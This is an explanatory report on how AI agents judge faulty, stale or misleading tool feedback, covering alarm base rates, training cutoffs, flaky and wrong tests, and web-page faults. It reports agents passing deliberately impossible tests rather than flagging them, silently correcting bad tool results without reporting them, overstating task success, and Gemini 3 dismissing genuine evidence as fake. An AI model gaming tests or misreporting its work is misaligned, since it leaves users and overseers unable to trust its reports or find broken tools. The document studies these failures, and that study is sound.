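Making models larger may be a slow way to improve their tolerance of tool faults. Zhu and colleagues found that this tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than general task performance does.

### How much an alarm is worth

Kraishan's rates make it possible to calculate how often an agent is right when it reports a problem. Suppose that 5% of a tool's results are quietly wrong and that it has no loud failures. In 1,000 results, the agent would respond like this:

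| | Reports a problem | Reports no problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result is wrong | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| Result is correct | 255 | 695 | 950 |
| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

Only 29 of the 284 alarms, about 10%, concern a wrong result. The agent catches more than half of the wrong results, but correct results are so much more common that most alarms are false. An alarm raises the probability that a result is wrong from 5% to 10%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 3%. If only 1% of results were wrong, about 2% of alarms would be correct.

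The actual false-alarm rate is probably lower than 26.8%, because some of the alarms counted as false may have been comments on real errors. The simulated environments produced genuine errors, such as failed logins and low-balance messages. Kraishan excluded trials in which the call under study returned one of these errors, but an agent could still have been commenting on an error from an earlier step. If such comments made up half of the 26.8%, 19% of alarms would be correct. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 3%.

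Code can reach rates that low. With 5% of results wrong, an alarm from Panthi and Abdelfattah's learned rules would be right about 75% of the time on the benchmark's faults. For faults based on real incidents, which the rules detect less often, it would be right about 63% of the time. An alarm from their format-only version would be right 14% of the time, little better than one from the agents in Kraishan's study, because that version flagged so many correct results. Adding more checks adds false alarms. Six independent checks that each flag 1% of correct results would together flag almost 6% of them.

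The share of wrong results matters as much as the quality of the detector, and few people know that share for their own tools. If 1% of results were wrong, only 37% of even the learned rules' alarms would be correct. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran these rules on 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools, and the rules flagged 0.80% of them. This does not give the true fault rate, because nobody confirmed every flag and the rules miss some faults.

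An agent that discarded every result it found suspicious would therefore throw away about nine correct results for each wrong one. Suspicion is a better reason to run a quick check than to reject the result. A failed check written in code is stronger evidence of an error than the agent's suspicion, at least when the rule rarely flags correct results.

### Recovering without saying so

An agent can also reach the right answer after a bad result without ever mentioning the problem. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, an ICML workshop paper, Mittal (2026) took successful runs on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, replaced one important tool result with a faulty one, and let the agent continue with working tools. The study included 3,175 of these altered runs, with three models and six kinds of fault.

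The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that Mittal judged. In 54.8% of all judged runs, it was correct but did not acknowledge that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B recovered 71% to 78% of the time. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but they usually did not notice wrong evidence that was fluently written.

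The recovery rate is high because the test made recovery easy. The agents had already answered each question correctly once, and every later tool result was sound, so they had a good chance of finding the right fact again. The stock agent can't recover this way if it reads the cached value of 45 and stops.

In an arithmetic test by Adeniji and colleagues, models also often failed to mention that the calculator had returned a wrong value and continued with the right one without re-running the calculation. This happened in 10% of faults for one model and 85% for another. These shares are approximate because software identified the cases by searching for key phrases.

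When an agent corrects a wrong tool result without reporting it, the user gets a correct answer, but nobody learns that the calculator is broken. A harness that counts a tool's confirmed mistakes has nothing to record, and the next agent to use the calculator may not be able to do the sum without it.

It is hard to measure whether an agent has noticed a bad result. In Adeniji and colleagues' study, two people independently judged whether agents had checked their results, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance. Agreement was better in Kraishan's study, which asked the simpler question of whether the agent treated a result as a problem. There, the judging model and a human gave the same answer on 86% of 92 trials. A test that deliberately inserts the faults can avoid much of this difficulty by recording the value the tool returned, the true value and the value the agent then used.

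## Working out what is out of date: the model's memory, the page or the cache

When a tool result contradicts what the model remembers, both may have been right when someone wrote them down. An office may have changed hands after the model's training ended, or the search tool may have returned an old page. A live call shows only when the agent asked, and the content it returns can be much older. An agent can usually sort this out in five steps:

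1. Get today's date from a trusted source outside the model, such as the harness's clock.
2. Date the memory. It can be no later than the training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing.
3. Date the result by when someone recorded the information, which may be long before the tool returned it.
4. Estimate how often facts of this kind change.
5. Weigh the two. If both were probably right at the time, prefer the later one, and use the rate of change to judge whether even that one still holds.

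Suppose it is November 2026 and a user asks who holds an office. The model's memory dates from May 2025 and gives A as the holder. A page from September 2026 names B. If both were right at the time, A has since left office and B is the better answer. If the page were from 2023, the memory would be newer and A would be the better answer, even though the page came from a live search.

### How fast facts expire

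The simplest model assumes that a fact is equally likely to change in any month, however long it has already lasted. The probability that it has not changed after time t is then

P(unchanged) = exp(−λt)

where λ is the average number of changes per year. An office that changes hands every five years on average has a λ of 0.2. The 18-month-old memory still holds with probability exp(−0.2 × 1.5), or 0.74, and the two-month-old page with probability exp(−0.2 × 2/12), or 0.97. The table applies the formula to other facts, with rough guesses for the rates.

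| Fact | Average time between changes | 10-minute-old reading | 2-month-old page | 18-month-old memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of a busy part | 4 hours | 0.96 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Latest version of a program | 3 months | 1.00 | 0.51 | under 0.01 |
| Holder of an office | 5 years | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Capital of a country | 200 years | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The formula also gives an age limit for a result. For an agent to be 95% sure that a fact has not changed, the result can be no older than about one twentieth of the average time between changes. This limit is three months for the office and 12 minutes for the stock count.

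The 0.74 and the 0.97 can't be compared directly to decide between A and B. The 0.74 was the chance, before the agent saw the page, that A was still in office. It can replace the 90% prior for A assumed in the earlier A/B example. By September 2026 the memory was 16 months old, so there was a 77% chance that A still held the office and a 23% chance of a change. If the model assigns B a one in five chance of being the successor, the prior for B is 0.23 × 0.2, or about 5%.

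If the tool is right 95% of the time and wrongly returns B on 0.5% of calls, applying Bayes' rule as before gives a 90% probability that B held the office in September, and the probability for A falls to 8%. The probability that B still holds the office is about 87%, because it may have changed hands again since September.

The result is very different if the model remembers B as A's predecessor. The tool might then wrongly return B on 4% of calls, as in the earlier typical-mistake case, and perhaps only one change in 50 returns a predecessor to office. The same calculation now gives B a 10% chance of being the current office-holder and A a 69% chance. A returned name therefore suggests an old page if the model remembers that person holding the office before A, and a recent change if it has never connected the person with the office.

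### Where a constant rate fails

Many changes happen on known dates. Suppose an office with a four-year term changes holders at half of all elections and almost never in between. It changes hands every eight years on average, so the formula gives an 83% chance that an 18-month-old memory is still correct. The real chance is nearly 100% if no handover date fell within those 18 months and 50% if one did. For such an office, the agent should look up the date of the last election before relying on the average.

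Changes also come in groups. When a government falls, most of its ministers leave at about the same time. An agent that learns of a new prime minister should therefore trust its memory of the finance minister less, although the formula treats the two posts separately.

The rate of change is often uncertain, and using an average rate makes old information look less reliable than it is. Suppose half of a group of posts change every two years on average and the other half every ten. Their average rate is 0.3 changes a year, which gives a five-year-old memory a 22% chance of still being correct. The true share of unchanged posts is 34%, because the slow half changes much less than the average rate suggests.

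The user's question can also be evidence that a value has changed. People ask about an office more often when it has just changed hands, and someone who asks for "the new chancellor" implies that it has. However, a value can change and then change back, as when a stock count of 45 falls and a delivery restores it. The formula gives the probability that the value never changed, so it understates the chance that the old value is correct.

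Some facts change on a fixed schedule, so an agent doesn't need to estimate the probability that they are out of date. An agent that remembers someone's age should calculate the current age from the birth date. Similarly, it can interpret "three years ago" on an old page by counting back from the page's date.

### How old the model's memory is

The formula requires the memory's age, and a model's own account of its training cutoff is a poor guide to that age. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. The events were ones that nobody could have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and a statistical method then identified dates after which the scores dropped sharply. The table compares those dates with the cutoffs given by developers and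 by the models themselves.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
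| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Most of these models gave an earlier cutoff date than their developer did. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model's memory of who held the five-year office had a 46% chance of still being right, calculated from the cutoff the model gave. The chance was 68% using the measured cutoff and 81% using OpenAI's. An agent that relied on the model's own date would therefore put too little trust in a fairly good memory.

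A model's knowledge can also decline gradually, which a single cutoff date doesn't show. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then to December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model's main training data ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic then added a smaller amount of newer text. If so, the model could know about a 2024 election but not about a change of minister in the same month.

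Refusals complicate the measurement, because developers may train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date even if its training data covers some of those events. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after its second drop. gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% of questions about events after its measured cutoff, so it often guessed about events that were probably not in its training data.

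Developers have begun to publish more than one cutoff date for a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from a "training data cutoff", although both are June 2026 for that model. Neither date gives the age of a particular memory. An agent can estimate that age more closely by recalling the latest dated event that involves the fact. If the model remembers A giving a speech as office-holder in March 2025, its memory of A is at least that recent, unless it made up the speech.

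### Why models misjudge the present

An error in today's date affects the formula as much as an error in the cutoff. If a model uses the end of its training data as today's date, t is zero and every memory appears certain to still be true.

A model has no clock, and everything it learned in training comes from before its cutoff. It may mistake its lack of memories of 2026 for evidence that 2026 has not arrived, when it would lack them either way. It can infer that the cutoff has passed, because developers release models only after training them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and does not plan to retire it before September 2027, so nearly all of the model's use falls between two months and well over a year after its training data ends. Without a clock, its best guess for today's date would be somewhere in that range.

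A harness can supply the date in the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation. How thoroughly this works is less clear. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, a Stanford University study, tested two ways in which a model can reveal what year it takes the present to be:

- The declarative year is the year the model gives when asked directly. The study averaged the answers to ten differently worded requests.
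- The associative year comes from verb tense. The model continues the phrase "In [year] there" for one year after another. The associative year is the first for which "is", "are" or "will" becomes more likely than "was" or "were".

The two years come from different stages of training. A model learns the associative year from the large body of text it is first trained on. In 13 models trained only this far, the associative year was within about ten months of the cutoff on average. The declarative year settles later, when developers train the model on example conversations. Before that stage, the small open model OLMo2-1B gave 2011 on average, and its answers varied widely with the prompt's wording. Afterward, it consistently gave 2023. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the example conversations, it gave 2223.

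They then tried to change the year with the system prompt "The current year is", followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B that they had trained on such prompts declared the right year in 94.6% of cases, but its associative year matched in only 1.7%. Other models varied widely. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B both declared the right year every time, but the associative year matched in 1.1% of cases for the 9B model and 53.3% for the 27B model.

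The 1.7%, or six of the 351 years tested, makes the problem look worse than it is for an ordinary agent, which rarely needs to move its sense of the present by more than two or three years. The model's associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt, so all six matches must have been among the twelve target years in that range. Prompting therefore worked for about half of the years near the cutoff and none of the distant ones.

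Editing the model's weights did not solve the problem either. Edits aimed at the associative year brought it to within six years of the target but left the declarative year at about 2023. Edits aimed at the declarative year left the associative year near 2022. So a model can state today's date correctly and still choose words as if that date were in the future. The study did not test whether such a model also rejects recent search results.

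### Models that rejected the date

Gemini 3, a Google model released on November 18, 2025, rejected recent evidence in one well-known case. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had early access and tried the model the day before its release. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) describes the exchange, based on Karpathy's posts on X. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it kept answering that the year was still 2024. "The model refused to believe me that it is 2025", Karpathy wrote, as quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. When he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google search results, it replied that they were fakes and listed supposed signs of AI manipulation.

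Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. With search on, the model checked the day's headlines, accepted that it was November 2025 and apologised for doubting the evidence.

The model's suspicion made sense given its starting belief. Suppose it put the chance that it was late 2025 at 1 in 10,000, and assumed that one user in 100 would fake this kind of material. Forgery is then about 100 times more likely than the date being right, so the evidence raises the probability of late 2025 to only 1%. If the model had started at 50%, the same evidence would have raised it to 99%. The mistake was in the prior, which would have been much higher if the model had allowed for its own release after training.

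The model may have accepted the search results because they came through the harness, where a user cannot easily forge them. But by then it had also seen all of Karpathy's evidence, and this was a single conversation with no other to compare it to.

Later reports show that a model can still fail to work out what is out of date, even when it is given the date or a working search tool. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, a newsletter writer describes asking Gemini 3 to edit an article. The system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025. The model wrote in its reasoning that it must treat this "as a purely fictional scenario", and questioned whether GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, was real.

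*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes a case from February 2026 in which the model had search turned on and the correct date in its prompt, but its reasoning still described news about the US vice president as "almost certainly simulated". Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main drawback was the time it spent working out whether the present was real. These examples come from individual users who chose them because they were odd, so they don't show how often this happens.

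The harness can determine whether a model gives the right date. In an earlier thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, users reported that the same model gave the right date in the Gemini app but a date in 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. One reply explained that the app gives the model tools for finding the date.

### What developers tell their models

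*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), from the Indonesian version of Anthropic's documentation, contains the system prompt dated November 9, 2026. The prompt gives Claude the current date and time and puts its reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of May 2026. Claude should answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if they were talking to someone from today. For current office-holders, it should give the most recent name it knows, warn that this may be out of date and point the user to web search. If it cannot check a claim about events after the cutoff, it should neither confirm nor deny it.

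Under that last rule, a model in Gemini's position would have told Karpathy that it could not verify the headlines, without calling them fake. The rule is still rather cautious, because a user who reports that B took office in August is usually right. An agent with a search tool should look it up. Anthropic's *System prompts* says the published version is one used in some chats with search turned off, and the versions for chats with search are unpublished.

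Sometimes a developer also has to supply individual facts. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president. The model's memory ended before his return to office but included his false claim to have won the 2020 election. A true report that he was president therefore resembled the earlier false claim, and without the statement in the prompt, the model would deny it. Anthropic removed the statement from the prompt for Claude 4.7, whose knowledge extends to January 2026. Notes like this work for a few prominent facts, but no prompt can list everything that has changed.

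A date in the system prompt can become stale because the harness normally writes it once, at the start of the session, and the agent may then work past midnight or for several days. The blog post *Temporal Context Injection* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends giving the agent a clock tool for such sessions.

### Dating a page or a cached value

A tool result can have several dates. Suppose the inventory tool returns a stock count at 9:00 from a cache that copied the database at midnight, and warehouse staff last counted the shelf at 18:00 yesterday. The count is 15 hours old, but a harness that stamps each result with the time of the call would make it look new. Web caches can use the `Age` response header to report how long they have stored a copy, but the model sees this header only if the harness passes it on.

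Under the decay model, a nightly cache is usually out of date for a part whose stock changes often. If the stock changes every four hours on average, a cached count is still current with probability 0.78 one hour after the refresh and 0.14 after eight hours. Averaged over calls spread evenly through the day, the probability is 0.17. The same cache would be adequate for the part's weight or manufacturer, which rarely change. A screenshot can go out of date much faster, even before the agent clicks on anything in it.

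Web pages have dates too, but the text may be newer or older than the date shown. A publisher can edit a 2023 article today and leave the old date in place, while another site may print today's date above text that hasn't changed in years. The page's content gives a partial check, because text that mentions an event must have been written after it. But a page that mentions nothing recent isn't necessarily old, since new pages can repeat old facts.

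Researchers who test forecasting agents run into this problem because they ask about past events and have to hide everything published afterwards. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) restricted the search engine to pages from before the forecast date, blocked the sites that listed the outcomes, and used a language model to screen the remaining results for later information. A second model audited what was left and still flagged later information in 1.5% of the results. The date filter alone would presumably have let through more. A page that is newer than its date is mostly harmless to an agent at work, but the 1.5% shows that even a careful filter can't guarantee a page's date. Murphy's audit did not look for old text under a new date.

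An agent needs to know when a result was produced, because the content alone may not show that it is out of date. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) tested this with agents that configure routers, the devices that direct traffic through a network. After a change, the system had to decide from collected readings whether the network was working. In one condition, the researchers took readings from a working network, caused a fault, and then submitted the old readings. A check of the content alone accepted the old readings in all nine cases, while a version that also checked freshness rejected them every time. When the researchers took new readings after the fault, both versions rejected them.

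The content check could not detect the old readings because, like the cached 45, they looked exactly as they had when the network worked. A second experiment is more telling because the problem was visible in the text. The researchers took six sound sets of evidence and made four faulty copies of each, including one with an outdated snapshot. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24 faulty copies. A short program with a rule for each kind of fault rejected all 24, though the people who wrote it knew which faults to look for.

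Their system checks freshness with a counter that goes up by one whenever an agent successfully changes the network's configuration, and it stores the counter's value with each reading. If the counter has changed since a reading was taken, the reading counts as stale and the system must take it again. The check doesn't need to estimate how long a reading will last or assume anything about λ, and it works even if the change came a second after the reading. It can be wasteful, because a change to one router makes the readings from every other router count as stale too.

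The counter registers only changes made through the system. For the stock agent, it would mark the cached 45 as stale after the agent's own order, but not after customers ordered 33 parts overnight, unless the shop's order system also advanced the counter. If a change isn't reported to the harness, the agent still has to rely on the age of the reading and a guess at how quickly the value changes.

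## Reading feedback from code runs and web pages

Feedback from a program or a web page is harder to interpret than a stock count, which is either right or wrong, because an accurate result can still lead to the wrong conclusion. When a test fails, the agent has to work out why. A screenshot may show the page as it was a few seconds ago, before it changed.

Suppose the stock agent has to write a function that determines when to reorder a part. The specification is to reorder when fewer than 20 are in stock.

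| Feedback | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The code compiles | It follows the rules of the language | Whether it reorders at the right level |
| The compiler reports an error | The compiler could not process the code with these settings and libraries | Where the mistake is, since the compiler names the line where it got stuck |
| The program runs to the end | Nothing stopped it on this input and this machine | Whether the output is right, and what happens on other inputs |
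| A test fails | The output differed from the expected value, or something stopped the test | Whether the code, the test or the machine is at fault |
| A test passes | The output matched in the cases the test checks | Every other case |

### Four reasons for a failed test

| Reason | Example | What separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| The code is wrong | The function reorders only below 10 | The test fails on every run and every machine, and its expected value agrees with the specification |
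| The test is wrong | The test expects a reorder at exactly 20 | The test fails just as steadily, but its expected value contradicts the specification |
| The test is flaky | The test reads the stock from a live service that sometimes times out | The test passes and fails on the same code and the same machine |
| The machine failed | The database library is missing | The test fails on every run here, but passes on another machine |

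When a test fails, the error message is the easiest evidence to check. If the test compared two values and they differed, the code or the test is probably wrong. If the run stopped before the comparison because of a missing library or a refused connection, the environment is more likely to be the cause, although broken code can also crash early.

The agent can then rerun the test without changing anything, which may reveal that the test is flaky. It can also run the test on the code from before its edit. If the test fails in the same way, the edit did not cause the failure. This check doesn't work for a test of a new feature, which ought to fail on the old code, so the agent should instead use an older test that needs the same libraries. The agent can then compare the failing test's expected value with the specification to tell whether the code or the test is wrong.

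Agents often don't check whether a failing test also failed on the code they started from. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend the same program in stages, agents usually dismissed failures in their own tests. They made this check first in only 23 of 321 such cases (7.2%).

Sometimes the test runs a different version of the code from the one the agent wrote. Python keeps a compiled copy of each file and normally reuses it if the file's size and timestamp have not changed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that set their edits aside and then restored them, leaving compiled copies of the original code that still seemed current. The grader loaded those copies, so its verdict was stale. The researchers fixed this by deleting the compiled copies before each test.

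### How much a rerun shows

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent's code has a bug, and a bug always makes the test fail. The test also has a 5% flake rate, meaning that it fails on 5% of runs when the code is correct. After one failure, the probability of a bug is

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 83%

If flaky failures are independent, correct code fails twice in a row with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. Two failures therefore raise the probability of a bug to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.0025), or 99%.

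This calculation does not hold for a missing dependency, which makes the test fail every time. If lasting causes like this account for all of the 5%, correct code that has failed once is certain to fail again, so the second failure is no further evidence of a bug. The middle column below shows a more realistic mixture, in which the machine has a lasting fault 1% of the time and correct code otherwise fails on 4% of runs by chance.

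| Observation | Chance of a bug if flakes are independent | If some causes last | If all causes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 failures | 99% | 96% | 83% |
| 10 failures | Almost 100% | 96% | 83% |

In the mixed case, reruns after the second are nearly worthless. The agent would learn more from one run on a different machine.

When a test verdict changes on a rerun, lasting causes can be much more common than random ones. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran the tests behind 1,929 recorded verdicts on agents' code, six times each. Only two evaluations gave mixed results when repeated under the same conditions, while another 23 disagreed with the recorded verdict all six times. Nine of these 23 needed a web address that the isolated test machine could not reach, and seven followed a change to the list of required tests.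 The other seven disagreements disappeared on a second machine, and Ding and colleagues did not find their cause.

They also tested solutions on tasks they chose because the reference solution changed a library version. When the machine had only the libraries that the reference solution needed, six of 15 previously accepted solutions failed on all three runs. All six passed once the libraries they needed were available. An agent that saw only those failures might have rewritten correct code.

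A flaky test can also fail so often that the code appears to have a bug. In *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026) collected 86 tests of whole web applications that had both passed and failed on the same version of the code. One test, which waited up to 90 seconds for live price data, failed 44 times and passed three times. If those runs were independent, an agent that ran the test ten times would have about an even chance of seeing only failures.

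Reading a test's code is a poor substitute for running it. Gültekin and colleagues could identify a cause from the test code and the log for only 42% of the 86 tests. The cause they identified most often was a network or outside service. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) found that language models without special training struggled to recognise flaky tests from their code.

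People often need several reruns as well. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 52,610 builds (automated runs that compile and test a project) that developers had rerun. About 68% changed outcome without a code change, and 10,406 of these needed more than one rerun. The 68% overstates how common flakiness is, because developers mostly rerun builds they already suspect are flaky.

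A pass on the second run does not prove that the code is correct, because some bugs are intermittent. For instance, two parts of a program might update the same record in an unpredictable order. Suppose one bug in five is intermittent and makes the test fail half the time. With the same 20% prior and 5% flake rate, the probability of a bug after a failure followed by a pass is 21%, almost the same as before the two runs. An agent that reruns a test until it passes and then reports success ignores the evidence from the failures.

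The probability that a failed test indicates a bug also depends on how often the agent's code is wrong. If the code is wrong only 5% of the time, one failure of the same test raises the probability of a bug to 51%. As coding agents improve, a larger share of their failed tests will therefore be caused by problems with the test or the machine.

### When the test is wrong

Audits of coding benchmarks show how often this happens. SWE-bench and its successors give an agent an issue from a real software project and grade its fix with tests based on the ones the project's developers wrote. For OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests rejected correct solutions because they required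 particular implementation details. These were the hardest tasks, so the share of flawed tasks in the full set of 500 is probably lower.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human checks found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. From these counts, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

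Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of the same 731 tasks, or 66%. This figure is higher partly because it includes small corrections. For 223 tasks, the only individual change was to the files that run and grade the tests. Another 141 tested behaviour that the instructions never mentioned, and in 15 the instructions contradicted the tests. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained.

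An agent that finds a wrong test should report it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents pass such tests instead of reporting them. The researchers changed tests so that no correct program could pass, and told the agents to follow the specification. When they changed a single expected value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% of the altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems.

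Another version added a check that contradicted an existing one. GPT-5 passed 54% of these SWE-bench tasks, but only 9% when it could stop and flag the task for a person. The same option lowered o3's rate from 49% to 12% but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. On the LiveCodeBench version, GPT-5's rate also depended on the prompt, falling from 92% under the loosest one to 1% under one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test.

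Those models are now more than a year old. In a case from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that one test contradicted an example in the specification. It refused to special-case the answer and proposed correcting the test's expected value instead. The study's scoring rule still counted the case as a failure. In the scenario, a colleague had pressed for the release to go ahead. One case can't show how often current models notice wrong tests.

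### When a passing test checks too little

If the only test of the reorder function checks that 45 parts do not trigger an order, a function that never orders anything would pass. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a real case in which GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that processes incoming mail. The test checked that the function returned 0 and made no calls in a particular situation. It still passed when the researchers replaced the function's entire body with an instruction to return 0.

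A passing test is stronger evidence that the code is correct when the test catches a larger share of bugs. With the same 20% prior probability of a bug and 5% flake rate, a pass lowers the probability of a bug to about 3% if the test catches 90% of bugs, but only to 16% if it catches 30%.

Many wrong solutions have passed weak tests. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to insufficiently tested tasks from two versions of SWE-bench. The new tests rejected 28.4% of 599 previously accepted solutions in one version and 15.7% of 584 in the other. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used a less selective sample, the accepted solutions of three tools, and ran all the developers' tests on them, whereas the benchmark had run only some. On average, 7.8% of the solutions were wrong.

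Stricter tests can also reject correct code. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generated extra tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS researchers first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 tasks because they were tied to details of the reference solution. The revised tests then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted solutions, and some of those rejections may still be mistakes.

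An agent's own tests are especially weak evidence because it can make the same mistake in the code and the test. If it misreads "reorder when fewer than 20 remain" as "20 or fewer", it will write a function that reorders at 20 and a test that expects this. In *FeatureArc*, only 52.7% of stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests. Some agents tested every requirement and still failed, most often because of wrong logic or a misread specification.

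Showing a model buggy code can also lead it to write a test that passes only when the bug is present. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), 3.84% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code were of this kind, compared with 0.46% of those written from corrected code. Tests that caught the bug made up 2.98% of those written from buggy code and 8.51% of those written from corrected code. *CITYWALK* (2025) describes a similar problem when models repair failing tests. The error message shows what the program returned, and the model may copy that value into the test as the expected result.

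These missed mistakes accumulate. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents completed an average of 95% of requests when each came separately, but 51% in chains. They stopped once their own tests passed, and the next request started from broken code. Asking an agent to review the code helped little, since only 53% of its verdicts on correctness were right.

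An agent can check whether its tests catch errors by breaking the code on purpose. If it makes the reorder function always return "no" and every test still passes, the tests are too weak. Taking expected values from the specification before looking at the code also helps, particularly at boundaries such as 19 and 20. As with any other tool, the harness should confirm from its log that the tests ran.

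### What a web page leaves out

A web page's text may load before the scripts that fill in the prices or make the buttons work, so an agent that reads the page too early sees an ordinary page with something missing. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tested this by placing a program between web agents and the sites they used. The program could delay a page, replace it with an error or block its scripts. The agents used GPT-4o on three existing benchmarks, and the table shows the share of tasks they completed.

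| Benchmark | No fault | Server error | Network error | Network error, with advice to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 30% | 2% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, the agents usually gave up after a network error, taking about three steps per task instead of 13. Adding advice to the prompt to refresh the page after a temporary error restored nearly all the lost successes on WebVoyager but none on REAL. GPT-4o is an old model and its scores were low to begin with, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents fail.

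Slow scripts cause silent failures. Delays of more than five seconds clearly hurt the performance of agents on WebArena and REAL, while the WebVoyager agent, which used different software to control its browser, tolerated delays of up to 30 seconds. Waiting for a particular element to appear, such as the price, is safer than waiting for a fixed time.

Newer models still have trouble with unstable pages. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 149 tasks across clean and disturbed versions of ten purpose-built websites. On average, runs reached about 54% of their intermediate goals on the clean sites, 46% when some clicks and typed text randomly had no effect, 43% with pop-ups, and 26% when buttons required a double click without any indication. People reached every goal in all versions. The agents also reported success too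 often, in the worst case claiming 5.3 times as many completed tasks as they had achieved.

Misreading the screen seems to be a smaller problem than misjudging its timing or meaning. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents, most of them using GPT-5.5, with 42 kinds of disturbance to web pages and phone apps. Relative to the clean version, changes to the screen's appearance reduced success by 16.0%, misleading or contradictory content by 26.7%, and delays and interruptions by 35.3%. Agents that read the page's underlying structure were not consistently more robust than those that relied on screenshots. Each agent had only ten steps per attempt, which may have made delays and interruptions more harmful.

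A page can also show the agent information that doesn't apply to the user. If the agent's browser runs on a server in the United States, a supplier's site may show it a price in dollars without tax, while a user in Germany would see a higher price in euros. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) also mentions A/B tests, in which a site shows different versions to different visitors. Reloading the page usually returns the same version, so the agent should check the currency, language and delivery country, and set the location to the user's if it can.

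Login walls, regional blocks and deleted pages are lasting faults, so retrying doesn't help and the agent has to look for the information elsewhere. *AgentHeal* (2026) points out that most tests of web agents use only temporary faults.

### Between the look and the click

An agent that works from screenshots finds a button, decides what to do and then clicks where it saw the button. If the page scrolls in the meantime, the click lands on something else. Taking a new screenshot before every click would catch this, but locating the target each time is slow.

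In *TWS-V* (November 2026), Li and Wang tested a more lightweight check. Just before the agent clicks, their system takes a new screenshot and compares the area around the target with the same area in the old one. It also checks how old the evidence is and whether it belongs to the right page. If everything matches, the agent clicks. Otherwise, the system locates the target again, which they call re-grounding, and checks the new position before using it. If that fails too, the agent doesn't click.

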